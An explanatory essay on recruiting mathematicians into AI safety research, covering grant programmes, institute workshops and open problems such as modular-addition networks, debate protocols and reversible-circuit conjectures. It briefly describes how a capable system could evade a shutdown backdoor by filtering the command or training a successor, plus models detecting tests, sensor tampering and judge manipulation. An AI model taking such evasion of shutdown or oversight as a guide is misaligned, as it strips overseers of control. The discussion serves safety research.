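Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, has a project with her colleague Surya Ganguli on the algorithms that train neural networks. Current algorithms often find a good network, but which one they find is hard to predict. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca previously developed an alternative whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The grant will pay for larger-scale tests, including tests of whether the method can steer training towards aligned solutions that are more complicated than the misaligned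 ones.

Also at Stanford, Ben Van Roy will try to build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E Faculty Among AI Alignment Project Awardees*. The statistician John Duchi leads a second project, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, on what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Another grant went to the economists Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak for work on trust and misalignment between people and AI, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

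Of these projects, Van Roy's has the least clearly defined problem, since a good definition of misalignment would be a large part of the result. The other researchers are mostly applying existing work to a new subject. Silverstein started with an algorithm, and Bergemann and Morris with a well-developed theory of incentives and information. Starting from existing work is practical for an established researcher because the first results don't depend on solving the definitional problems of AI safety.

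UK AISI's announcement lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the recipients' fields, but the announcements don't show how many of the 60 grants went to established theorists who were new to safety. Well-established theorists lead at least four of the projects above, but the announcements don't record whether they had worked on safety before. Other grants clearly went to people already in AI. One supports LawZero, the non-profit founded by the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and another pays five researchers in Tübingen to work full time on whether AI models can detect that they are being tested (ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026)).

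The project also attracted theorists as advisers. Shafi Goldwasser, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the founders of modern cryptography, sits on its board with Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University. Both told UK AISI they supported its search for provable guarantees. Lincoln's reason was that a solution has to survive optimisation pressure. A capable system may search hard for the one case where a safeguard fails, which ordinary testing can easily miss.

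In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer. By August the project's page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it still expected to offer other academic grants. A theorist who became interested after the first round, or who needed more than six weeks to think of a problem, would have to wait for another round.

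### One architecture or many problems

| | ARIA's theory call, 2024 | UK AISI's Alignment Project, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A plan that needs one shared language | Two broad goals and 11 research areas |
| What applicants did | Defined a subproblem by formal criteria | Stated a problem in up to 500 words |
| Help before the decision | A written call and a presentation | Four weeks with a sponsor, if shortlisted |
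| Length | About a year, with a possible second phase | Four months to two years |
| Money | Up to £3.5 million in the first year | £27 million in total |
| Projects | 22 | 60 |
| Use of the results | Part of a single definition | Each project stands alone |

Both funders wanted mathematicians to make their problems precise before they received funding, whereas MIRI had invited people to a workshop and let them look for definitions there. This makes the public grants easier to judge, but it favours applicants who can already see a well-posed problem in the area.

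Mathematicians in ARIA's programme have a reason to prefer one definition over another because their work has to fit a single architecture. If two teams describe uncertainty in incompatible ways, they will find out when they try to join their models, and the quarterly meetings are held partly to catch such problems. The disadvantage is that all the projects depend on the same plan. When ARIA gave up on worldwide gatekeepers, the theory kept its funding only because a general language for models and proofs has other uses, and narrower theory might have lost its purpose.

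UK AISI funds work on a range of separate problems, so if debate turns out not to work, Silverstein's work on training is unaffected. It is also easier for researchers to join, since an economist doesn't have to learn category theory or attend meetings about other researchers' theories. But nobody is responsible for combining the 60 sets of results, and a theorem about incentives and a theorem about training may rely on assumptions that no single system could satisfy.

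Neither design has run long enough to show which works better. For the narrower purpose of recruiting established researchers from many fields, the menu has started better. It drew applications from 466 institutions and funded leading economists, statisticians and physicists, while ARIA's call mostly reached people in the specialities it named.

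## What do workshops and semesters at research institutes achieve?

Research institutes ask for much less in advance than ARIA or UK AISI did. A mathematics or theory institute picks a subject, invites people who know something about it or want to learn, and gives them a place to work together for anything from a week to a year. Visitors keep their university posts and often come on sabbatical. They choose their own problems and don't have to state one before they arrive.

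Workshops and semesters at research institutes suit senior people because a professor can find out whether AI safety is interesting without resigning or writing a proposal in a field where they can't yet tell a good problem from a bad one. The invitation also comes from colleagues at a place they already respect, which P. could not offer Terence Tao.

But professors return to their students and unfinished papers when the term ends, and visitors who are free to work on anything may well choose something other than AI safety. In autumn 2026 the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz was on sabbatical at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. Since about 2009 she had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Then OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture. According to *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*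 (Aaronson, 2026), she spent the next few weeks almost entirely on trying to understand the proof, with help from Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, several other colleagues and the model GPT-6 Astra. By the end of October she had given two whiteboard talks on it. This was an excellent use of a sabbatical, but unplanned work like this can also draw visitors away from AI safety when an institute hopes they will take it up.

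### A year on language models in Berkeley

The Simons Institute started in 2012 with $60 million from the Simons Foundation. According to Channel Galaxy's *About Simons Institute*, it brings together leading theorists and promising young ones to explore deep unsolved problems about computation. In 2024–25 it ran a special year on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The year opened with a boot camp of introductory lectures. In one, Daniel Hsu of Columbia University spent 70 minutes explaining the transformer, the network design these models use (Class Central, *Introduction to Transformers*). A professor could learn the basics there alongside graduate students.

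Safety was one of many subjects. IVADO, a research consortium in Montreal, joined the Simons Institute for the second half of the year, from January to May 2025. IVADO (2024) promised a "relaxed setting" and topics ranging from grammar and neuroscience to the cost of training and the law. It planned long visits for eight to ten researchers and students from Canadian universities, and offered travel grants to others who wanted to attend one of three workshops. The workshop committee included the prominent theorists Boaz Barak of Harvard and Shafi Goldwasser and Umesh Vazirani of Berkeley.

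Many senior theorists were curious about language models but not drawn to safety. Two weeks before the safety workshop, Sanjeev Arora and Elad Hazan, both of Princeton, spoke at another workshop in the series. Judging by their titles in IVADO's *The Future of Language Models and Transformers*, Arora spoke about the models' skills and Hazan about a mathematical way of reducing the dimension of language.

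The safety workshop ran from 14 to 18 April 2025. Vazirani organised it with the machine learning researchers Yoshua Bengio, Siva Reddy and Sasha Rush. IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* describes its flavour as "futuristic" because it focused on how a superintelligent system could stay safe. One theme was the contrast between building such a system with reinforcement learning and with Bayesian methods. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for behaviour they like, and it may find ways of earning the reward that they didn't intend. A Bayesian system assigns a probability to each explanation of what it has observed, so in principle it can avoid an action whenever a reasonably likely explanation implies that the action is dangerous.

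The workshop had 23 talks, most of them an hour long, and lunch breaks of up to two hours. Its name refers to guarantees, but only two of the talk titles do. Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI asked whether methods for supervising stronger AI systems can come with guarantees that hold in the long run, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center spoke about getting probabilistic guarantees from a model's internal workings. Many of the other talks covered more practical topics, such as jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its rules) and how to monitor untrusted models.

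Most of the speakers came from machine learning, and many already worked on AI safety, including Irving, Hilton, ARIA's David Dalrymple, and Jacob Steinhardt, who had criticised MIRI's results in 2013. The speaker list is therefore weak evidence of recruitment. Any recruits were more likely to be in the audience, which included 32 professors and students from across Canada whom IVADO had sponsored to attend.

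IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) collects the impressions of some attendees. They noticed a growing effort to adapt formal verification and security proofs to language models, and liked how openly people discussed unfinished work. Members of the public interrupted one talk to call for a complete stop to AI development. The account lists no papers or collaborations that began that week, but it came out less than a month later, too soon for most papers.

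Several of the speakers soon had further dealings with one another. That July, Irving's institute launched the Alignment Project, which has Goldwasser on its board and later funded Bengio's LawZero. Daniel Murfet, who spoke on the last day in Berkeley, helped to organise the Sydney programme that autumn, and Goldwasser lectured there. They might well have made these connections without the workshop. Workshops are a good way to introduce people, but it is nearly impossible to tell afterwards which introductions mattered.

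### Watermarks and backdoors

The special year also included a 2024 workshop on alignment, trust and watermarking. Watermarking, which means marking text so that its maker can later recognise it, is a good example of what theorists can do with a problem they have stated well. Scott Aaronson devised a method soon after he joined OpenAI in 2022. He explained it at a UK AISI workshop in October 2025, in a talk he published as *Theory and AI Alignment*.

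A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and software picks a word at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's method replaces the random choice with one that only looks random. Suppose the model gives "big" and "large" a probability of 1/2 each. The software uses a secret key and the preceding words to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and picks the word with the higher number. Without the key, nobody can distinguish these numbers from random ones, so each word still seems to come up half the time.

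Someone who has the key can recompute the numbers. In text written without them, the numbers for the words used will average about 1/2. In the model's own text they will average about 2/3, because the software always picked the word with the higher of two numbers. After 100 such choices the gap is nearly six standard deviations, far too large to be luck. When the probabilities are unequal, the software raises each word's number to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is that word's probability, and picks the word with the largest result. Each word is then chosen with probability exactly *p*, so the quality of the writing doesn't suffer.

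OpenAI never used the method, partly because it feared that customers would leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind uses a very similar one in its Gemini models. The method can't mark text in which only one next word is plausible, and a student can remove the mark by asking for an essay in French and putting it through a translation program. Aaronson would like a watermark in the ideas, which would survive translation and paraphrase, but he doesn't know how to make or even define one.

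Backdoors, which are hidden instructions that change how a model behaves, raise a similar difficulty. Attackers might want one, but Aaronson points out that developers could also use one as an emergency stop, a secret phrase that makes the model shut itself down. The model must not be able to find the phrase by examining its own parameters. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues argued that certain kinds of model can contain backdoors that could be found only by solving a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible. Other researchers have since found technical problems with their paper.

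Even a perfectly hidden backdoor might not be much use against a clever system. The system could add a filter that overrides anything resembling a shutdown command, or train a successor that lacks the backdoor. Developers want a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up abilities it would rather keep, but nobody has formally defined this. Cryptographers contributed quickly in both cases because their field already had precise definitions of what it means to look random or to be infeasible to find. They had no such definitions for questions about meaning or about what an AI system wants. Aaronson admits that after several years he has no systematic answer to what theorists can do for alignment, only a collection of examples like these.

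### A place at the main conference

In June 2026 the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of theoretical computer science's main annual conferences, included a three-day workshop on trustworthy and interpretable AI in Salt Lake City. STOC's *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* argues that recent AI "has largely proceeded without engaging with the theoretical foundations" that theorists developed. It asks how to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, recognise AI-generated content, align a system with people who want different things, and ensure safety. To support its case for theory, it cites practical tools for AI that have already come from cryptography, statistics, learning theory and social choice theory (the mathematics of combining people's preferences).

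For a young theorist this may matter more than a week at an institute, because a hiring committee will recognise work that the main conference includes. However, most of these questions are about trust in today's products, and a theorist could spend a career on them without considering how to keep control of a system more capable than its makers.

Other institutes showed some interest too. In February 2026 EnCORE, a data science institute, held a workshop in San Diego on interpretability, including its theoretical foundations. In September the geometer Yevgeny Liokumovich spoke at the Fields Institute's *Lecture 05* in Toronto on mathematics for AI safety.

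Pure mathematicians have mostly been discussing their own profession. In October 2026, 32 of them from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days to plan for mathematical research in the age of AI. Their five working groups covered evaluating and publishing research, coordinated action, open-source tools, formal proof, and collaboration with AI companies. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) makes seven main recommendations. One of them mentions safety, as the last of three purposes for partnerships with industry and government. The organisers hadn't set out to discuss safety, so its small place in the report doesn't mean the summit rejected it. But mathematicians now have many ways to spend a few days thinking about AI without considering safety.

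### Six weeks in Sydney

The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's programme, from 3 November to 12 December 2025, was about safety from the start. Murfet organised it with the statistician Susan Wei and the pure mathematician Geordie Williamson. They thought plenty of mathematicians would like to help but "lack a clear entry point". One of their main goals was therefore to work out, with advice from experts on the most advanced AI systems, which questions should guide newcomers. This was more realistic than assuming those questions were already known.

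The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute lists about 30 sessions, some of which were conversations with practitioners. Edmund Lau of UK AISI, who had helped write the Alignment Project's call for research in learning theory, answered questions about the whole field. Chris Olah of Anthropic talked about his team's work on what happens inside neural networks. Another session covered AI policy.

Many of the others were about the theory of agents. Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University and Google DeepMind, gave two lectures on AIXI, his definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but it is precise enough to prove theorems about.

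Vanessa Kosoy gave seven talks, and in two of them objected to the assumption behind AIXI that an agent's beliefs and goals concern only its own actions and perceptions. An agent with such goals could achieve them by tampering with its own sensors. Kosoy thinks alignment requires goals about objective reality, and proposes a mathematical framework in which objective reality consists of information about computable logical facts.

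Kosoy's talk on 27 November was about learners whose hypotheses are all wrong. Much of learning theory assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, but the world is nearly always too complicated for that. Suppose a learner watches a stream of digits in which every second digit is 0 and the rest come from a process too complicated for it to model. An ordinary hypothesis has to give probabilities for all the digits, so each of the learner's hypotheses will be wrong about the complicated ones, and the learner may reject a hypothesis that predicts the zeros correctly.

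In imprecise probability, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The learner can then consider the hypothesis "every second digit is 0, and anything may happen in between", which is true. It can plan for the worst case that the hypothesis allows, and theorems can guarantee that it will eventually do about as well as that worst case permits. ARIA's theory call suggested the same kind of set. Like the guarantee for the storm-water tank, this one is worth little if the set is very wide. The talk drew mostly on two existing papers, one of them with Alex Appel, so these results did not come out of the six weeks in Sydney.

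Murfet and several of the speakers work on singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to describe how models with many equivalent parameter settings learn. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the set of good settings shrinks as the allowed error gets smaller. For example, a model might have one parameter *w*, between −1 and 1, whose best value is 0. If its error is *w*², getting the error below one in a million requires *w* to be within 1/1000 of zero. This is a thousandth of the available range, which about ten yes-or-no questions can locate. If the error is *w*⁴, *w* only has to be within about 1/32 of zero, which takes about five questions. The learning coefficient is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. Lau's talk on 20 November generalised this calculation to models whose good settings form complicated shapes.

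A Bayesian learner tends to favour solutions with a small coefficient, because more of the settings around them are nearly as good. In a talk called "Programs as Singularities", Will Troiani translated Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers, into a logic that allows infinitely small changes to a program's code. Two programs that always give the same answers may respond differently to such changes. Troiani hypothesises that this kind of geometry encodes how a system computes its answers, as well as what the answers are. If so, the geometry might help distinguish a network that is reliably well behaved from one that merely gives the same answers on every test.

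There are large gaps between this theory and real neural networks. Its main theorems are about Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by adjusting the parameters a little at a time to reduce the error. Ronan Hitchcock said in Sydney that existing methods seem able to measure the relevant geometry in very large networks, but that theorists don't understand well why they work. He tried to restate the question "Is training Bayesian learning?" more precisely. On the last day, Simon Pepin Lehalleur said that a central problem is to explain how the structure of a computation appears in the geometry, and that it has a few results and several open questions. He set aside most of what the theory might imply for deep learning.

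Goldwasser's lecture on 10 December started from cryptography, a more mature theory. Cryptographers have long assumed that an adversary controls the system they use, and looked for ways to trust its results anyway. One such way is the interactive proof, in which a weak but honest verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying.

For example, suppose the prover claims that two large diagrams of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier may have no practical way to check this alone, so it secretly picks one of the diagrams at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful prover can always tell if the diagrams are different, but if they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no clue and the prover has to guess. A prover who is lying therefore passes 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

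Goldwasser described how such methods could help people trust machine learning, including the output of language models. They are attractive for safety because the verifier can be much weaker than the system it questions. The two diagrams have exact definitions, but Aaronson, discussing the same family of theorems, points out that someone first has to write the claim in mathematical form. He reckons that formalising "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" is something like 90% of the problem.

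Peter Bartlett, a learning theorist at Berkeley, spoke on the same day about why it can help to train a network in steps so large that its error bounces up and down at first. The work is good mathematics about how AI systems learn, and he could present it at a safety programme without changing his research. An institute can attract senior speakers partly because it allows this, so their presence is weak evidence that they have taken up safety problems.

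The programme did produce some sharper questions, such as Hitchcock's, and a session on 8 December was meant to make sense of the various alignment agendas. However, the institute's published programme doesn't include a set of guiding questions that a newcomer could start from, so it isn't clear that the organisers met that aim. The questions in the talks mostly belong to existing lines of research, especially Kosoy's and singular learning theory, and a newcomer would need weeks to learn enough to work on them. Six weeks is long enough for that, which is an advantage over a workshop. The published programme lists the speakers but not the other participants, so we can't tell from it how many mathematicians came from outside the field and learned one of these theories.

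PIBBSS's London residency began less than four weeks later and lasted the same time, but had a different aim. Residents worked full time with mentors experienced in connecting deep mathematics to machine learning experiments. PIBBSS aimed for them to continue afterwards with charitable funding, either by starting research groups or by supporting other projects. An outsider can check later whether they did. A professor who returned to a tenured job with a promising question would have been a success in Sydney, but would not have met PIBBSS's target.

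### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

Jacob Tsimerman and Andrew Critch have designed the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) to keep people for longer than a workshop does. Tsimerman is its scientific director. Critch works at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley and knows the workshop format from MIRI.

MAISI is independent of any university or company, but Be Giant reports that it will run much like a mathematics department, with seminars on existing theory and new research, working groups and guest lectures. Tsimerman says he wants to get people up to speed quickly on what others have done. The San Francisco Bay Area is a convenient location because many AI companies and safety organisations are there, and Hemmadi reports that visitors will learn from and work with the people who build the most advanced models. Organisers in Sydney had to bring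 such people in for a talk or a question session.

MAISI plans to bring together up to 30 mathematics faculty members for its first research semester, which begins in January 2027. Thirty would be ten times the number of faculty who came to MIRI's workshops in all of 2013, and they would stay for months instead of a week. It would also be at least three times the number of long-term visitors that IVADO planned to send to Berkeley, some of whom were students. Everyone at MAISI will be there for AI safety, so visitors are more likely to end up discussing it over lunch.

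Coefficient Giving has provided the first $10 million, and the institute is looking for more donors. The $10 million is about $333,000 for each of 30 people, far more than most mathematicians earn in a semester, so it could probably pay for several semesters or for a permanent staff as well. Jackson reports that MAISI is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields. If some of those jobs last beyond a semester, visitors will have a way to stay, which the Simons Institute and Sydney did not offer.

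MAISI will have competition for mathematicians' time. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI committed $15 million in funding and resources to help mathematicians adapt to AI. According to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026), this will support workshops and other programmes where people can examine AI-assisted results, learn to use AI tools and agree on standards. Most mathematicians can attend such a programme without arranging a semester's leave or learning a new subject.

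It is less clear what the visitors will work on. According to Hemmadi, MAISI wants "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying the risks of AI. Tsimerman has also talked about using the numbers inside a neural network to work out what it has learned. Neither problem is well-posed yet. The first needs a definition of the harm whose probability is being estimated, and the second needs a definition of what it means for a network to have learned something. With 30 people, the institute can try several definitions at once, but it might also end up with working groups that each adopt their own, as can happen among separately funded grants.

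Publishing in lecture notes and blog posts will help at this stage. People can share a half-finished definition and find out within days that it doesn't work, whereas a journal would normally require a theorem and might take a year to accept it. But without referees, outsiders will need another way to judge the work. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had trouble judging MIRI's papers in 2016. Software can now check many proofs, but funders still have to judge whether a correct theorem about risk applies to the risks people are worried about.

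MAISI has no results yet, and its first semester will provide only partial evidence about recruitment. If 30 professors come, it will be the first programme to show that many established mathematicians are willing to spend several months on AI safety. By the summer it may also have produced notes that other researchers use. A professor who arrives in January 2027 and makes AI safety their main research won't count as having moved into the field until January 2028, and by then will probably have spent more than half of the year back at their own university.

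## What makes a safety problem one that an outsider can start on?

A professor at a research semester has a few months to find a problem and make progress on it. In *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*, an online forum discussion, a graduate student in mathematics wanted questions like whether some algorithm can solve a given mathematical problem within a given time. AI safety seemed to offer mostly questions about whether a real-world worry can be turned into a mathematical problem at all. One commenter agreed that nobody yet knew how to state most of the field's open problems precisely enough to settle them mathematically.

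Some crisp problems do exist, though they vary a good deal in how much of the original safety concern they capture. The four below run in order from a question about a tiny network, with every term defined, to one whose central term has no definition.

### Nine neurons

Levine's problem MAIS-06 is about a small network that adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo *p*, as on a clock with *p* hours. With *p* = 5, for example, 3 + 4 = 2. Each hidden neuron has one lookup table for *a* and another for *b*. It looks up both numbers, adds the two entries, squares the sum, and multiplies its own list of *p* output weights by the result. The network sums these lists over all its neurons. The total should be 1 in the position of the right answer and 0 everywhere else.

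Trigonometry provides one way of doing this. Let *A* = 2π*a*/5 and *B* = 2π*b*/5. Then

(cos *A* + cos *B*)² + (sin *A* − sin *B*)² = 2 + 2 cos(*A* + *B*).

Two neurons can compute the left-hand side, one with cosines in its tables and one with sines. The right-hand side depends only on *a* + *b*. Two more neurons produce sin(*A* + *B*) in a similar way, and another four do the same at double the frequency. A ninth supplies a constant. With suitable output weights, the network's output for each possible answer *c* is

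1/5 + (2/5)[cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/5) + cos(4π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/5)],

which is 1 when *c* is the right answer and 0 otherwise. Anybody who knows the method can recognise it in the weights, because each neuron's tables trace out a wave of a single frequency.

But a network with nine hidden neurons has 135 adjustable numbers, and other settings might also get all 25 sums exactly right. Some differ only trivially. For example, doubling the entries in a neuron's tables and dividing its output weights by four leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Others might use a method that nobody would recognise. MAIS-06 is the question of whether the geometrically simplest exact solutions must all use the readable method, apart from any neurons that contribute nothing. The simplest solutions are those with the smallest learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory that is small when many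 nearby settings are almost as good. To make the question precise, Levine restricts it to a bounded region that contains one of the readable solutions.

An outsider can start with the case of *p* = 5 and nine neurons. Levine suggests either using the problem's symmetries to classify the simplest exact solutions or using computer algebra to search for an unreadable one. A proof or a single counterexample would settle the question, and specialists could check either.

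A proof would connect a quantity that researchers can estimate in large networks to a mechanism that people can understand. This could help with safety because two networks may pass the same tests by different methods and then behave differently on new inputs. Such a proof would still be far from a result about language models. The small network sees all 25 sums in training, so there are no new inputs to test it on, and Bayesian learning differs from real training here too.

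### Levine's collection and its first answers

MAIS-06 is one of eight open problems in Levine's invitation. A public repository contains many more, along with research agendas and draft papers. One night in July 2026, an AI model wrote about 200 pages of problems while Levine slept. He had another model check whether they were open, well-posed and plausibly relevant to safety, and those that passed became the repository's first list.

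The eight problems aren't equally precise. In MAIS-07, on networks that learn in stages, the usual definition of the learning coefficient fails at the points where learning pauses, and finding the right replacement is part of the problem. MAIS-08 is more concrete and closer to a safety concern. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to move right, and kept doing so after they moved the coin. Levine reduces the game to one dimension and puts the coin in a random place in a small fraction of training episodes. The problem is to find the probability that a trained two-layer network still follows the wrong rule. For linear policies, the answer depends on how the designer encodes the inputs. Levine describes the two-layer problem as open even for a network of width two.

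*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) settles a smaller problem related to MAIS-06. The network has only one neuron, which outputs zero whenever the sum of its two table entries is negative. The problem is whether training almost always aligns this neuron with a single frequency, provided it responds to at least one input at the start.

Memana proved that it doesn't, for every prime *p* ≥ 5. Suppose the neuron responds only to the input 0 + 0, and its output weights lower the score of the right answer, 0. Training weakens the response to zero before the output weights have changed enough to help. The neuron then responds to no input, so training stops changing it. Its tables are flat apart from a spike at 0, and a spike contains every frequency in equal amounts. With *p* = 5 there are two frequencies, each accounting for exactly half of the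 variation. Slightly different starting points lead to much the same result, so a random start has a positive probability of ending this way.

Machine learning researchers already knew that neurons can die in this way. In a second counterexample, from an appendix first drafted by an AI model, the neuron stays active but memorises a single entry of the addition table. The two counterexamples together answer the question as stated, though it remains open for smoother neurons whose output is never exactly zero. They have little bearing on the safety worry behind the question, since a single neuron can't learn the whole addition table anyway.

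In Levine's checks, the model also found a gap in an older result, Critch's published proof of his bounded version of Löb's theorem. Critch corrected the hypothesis, and other researchers have since proved a version of the theorem in Lean. Mario Brčić maintains a public atlas of machine-checked results for the newer problems, including verdicts on submitted solutions.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. They proved that if both debaters play as well as possible, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

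The reason is easiest to see for a single long computation. Suppose Alice claims that a machine with *n* bits of memory will be in a certain state after 2ⁿ steps. She writes down the machine's state at the halfway point. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice writes down the state at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After *n* rounds, or about 30 for a billion steps, only one step is left, and the judge checks it. If Alice's original claim was false, at least one half was false at every stage, so Bob wins if he can always pick a false one. If her claim was true, she wins by telling the truth.

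Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser described in Sydney, can also reach PSPACE with only one prover. But a reply in *What are the coolest topics in AI safety* points out that they stop working when the computation queries a typical black box, whereas debate still works. Human judgement is a black box in this sense because nobody can write it out as a formula, so theorists have a good reason to study debate.

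The weakness of the 2018 argument is that Bob must always be able to tell which half is false. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what happens when he can't, a problem called obfuscated arguments. Alice can break an easy question into a hundred difficult subclaims, one of which is false. Bob may know that her conclusion is wrong but have no practical way to find the error. If he picks a subclaim at random, he has a one in a hundred chance of being right. The problem came up naturally in experiments.

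A protocol from 2024 avoided this problem by making debaters write out their whole argument, which gives up the main advantage of debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that doesn't require the whole argument. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability. Alice then picks a probability that she says is too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim. If she has hidden an error where neither of them can find it, Bob can give low probabilities, and she can't reliably show that any of them is wrong. Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice.

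This requires an assumption called stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument with a hundred steps that must all be true isn't stable, because if each step is true 99% of the time and the failures never overlap, the conclusion is never true. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct, so a lack of stability makes debate less useful but doesn't let false claims through.

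The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability by conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found the error, fixed it and became co-authors.

The three then wrote a successor with Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an AI system that defends a claim by saying most published papers in the area support it. Suppose Alice says two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so she is lying about at least a sixth of all papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, he has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie.

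If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can win by objecting that her argument is too sensitive. Otherwise they continue with the paper he picked, which Alice may divide into further subclaims. If she does this three times, with 99 subclaims each time, the lowest level has 970,299 subclaims. Bob's chance of reaching a false one is still at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, so a few hundred debates will very probably expose her.

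Li and colleagues also proved that, apart from constant factors, no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can find the flaw with fewer queries. A protocol that uses substantially fewer has to assume something more about human judgement, and proposing a plausible assumption is a good first step for an outsider. An easier first step is to choose a different rule for combining subclaims and calculate how sensitive it is.

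A solution would be a protocol with two proofs that specialists can check, one that an honest Alice can win when she is right and one that an honest Bob can win when she is wrong. The protocol would bear on safety fairly directly, since developers need a way to reward good work that is too complicated for people to check. But the theorems assume the judge's answers are true, so they don't apply when the judge makes systematic mistakes or a debater manipulates the judge. Only experiments can show how many real questions have stable arguments.

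Other theorists are bringing questions from their own fields to AI safety. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) uses cryptography to study whether an AI system can convince its overseers of something while hiding its evidence. It also extends an impossibility result to debate.

### Coincidences and reasons

The number e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of a whole number. Number theorists can explain this apparent coincidence by an unusual property of 163. Timothy Gowers has suggested a general principle that when an outrageous coincidence seems to happen in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

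The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to find such reasons for the behaviour of neural networks. In *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025), Eric Neyman of ARC turned Gowers's idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates where different inputs always give different outputs.

A reversible circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits can be called special if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. It would be an extraordinary coincidence for a randomly chosen circuit to be special. With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a one in a thousand chance of producing an output that does too. The expected number of such cases is therefore about a thousand, and the chance of there being none is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁰.

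The conjecture is that there is a checking program which takes a circuit and a string of advice, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

- for every special circuit, some advice of polynomial length makes the program accept;
- for at least 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The advice serves as the reason. It doesn't have to be a proof, because the program may accept a few circuits that aren't special. Without this tolerance, the program's existence would mean that every unsolvable puzzle of a very general kind has a short proof that it is unsolvable, which most complexity theorists doubt.

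An outsider could start by trying to build special circuits that have no short explanation. A counterexample has to be special without anyone having arranged it, or for a reason too long to write down. Designing a circuit to be special and then scrambling it with cryptography to hide the reason doesn't work if the advice can contain the original design and the scrambling key, and the program can check them. A complete refutation would prove that P differs from NP, so starting from a standard assumption in cryptography would be more realistic.

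The conjecture matters for safety because many things people want to know about an AI system also have the form "no input of this kind ever leads to an output of that kind." If the conjecture is true, there is more hope that when a network reliably avoids some disaster, there is a short explanation that a computer can check. If it is false, some systems may behave well for no reason that anybody could verify. Even a proof might not show how to find the explanations, and trained networks aren't random circuits.

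The conjecture is stated as exactly as MAIS-06 and more exactly than the general problem of designing a better debate. But it stands in for the vaguer question of what counts as a reason, and someone could settle the conjecture without answering that question. Kumar (2025), in *contributing to an open problems list*, a call for material for an alignment theory conference, reports that ARC had submitted both kinds of question, technical and conceptual.

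### Supposing the impossible

When people decide what to do, they consider what would happen if they did something else. This is harder to define for a computer program. If its code and inputs are fixed, its output is a mathematical fact, like a digit of π, so supposing that it does something else means supposing something logically impossible.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty in *Embedded Agency* with a program that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It should obviously take the $10, but it is hard to define "if I took the $10" so that the program reaches this conclusion for the right reason. There are at least three natural candidates for the definition.

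In ordinary logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if the program is going to take the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. Some programs can prove this about themselves. Suppose a program takes the $5 as soon as it proves that taking the $5 would get it $5 and taking the $10 would get it nothing. If there were such a proof, the program would take the $5, and both statements would be true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, and a program that finds it first will take the $5 instead of the $10.

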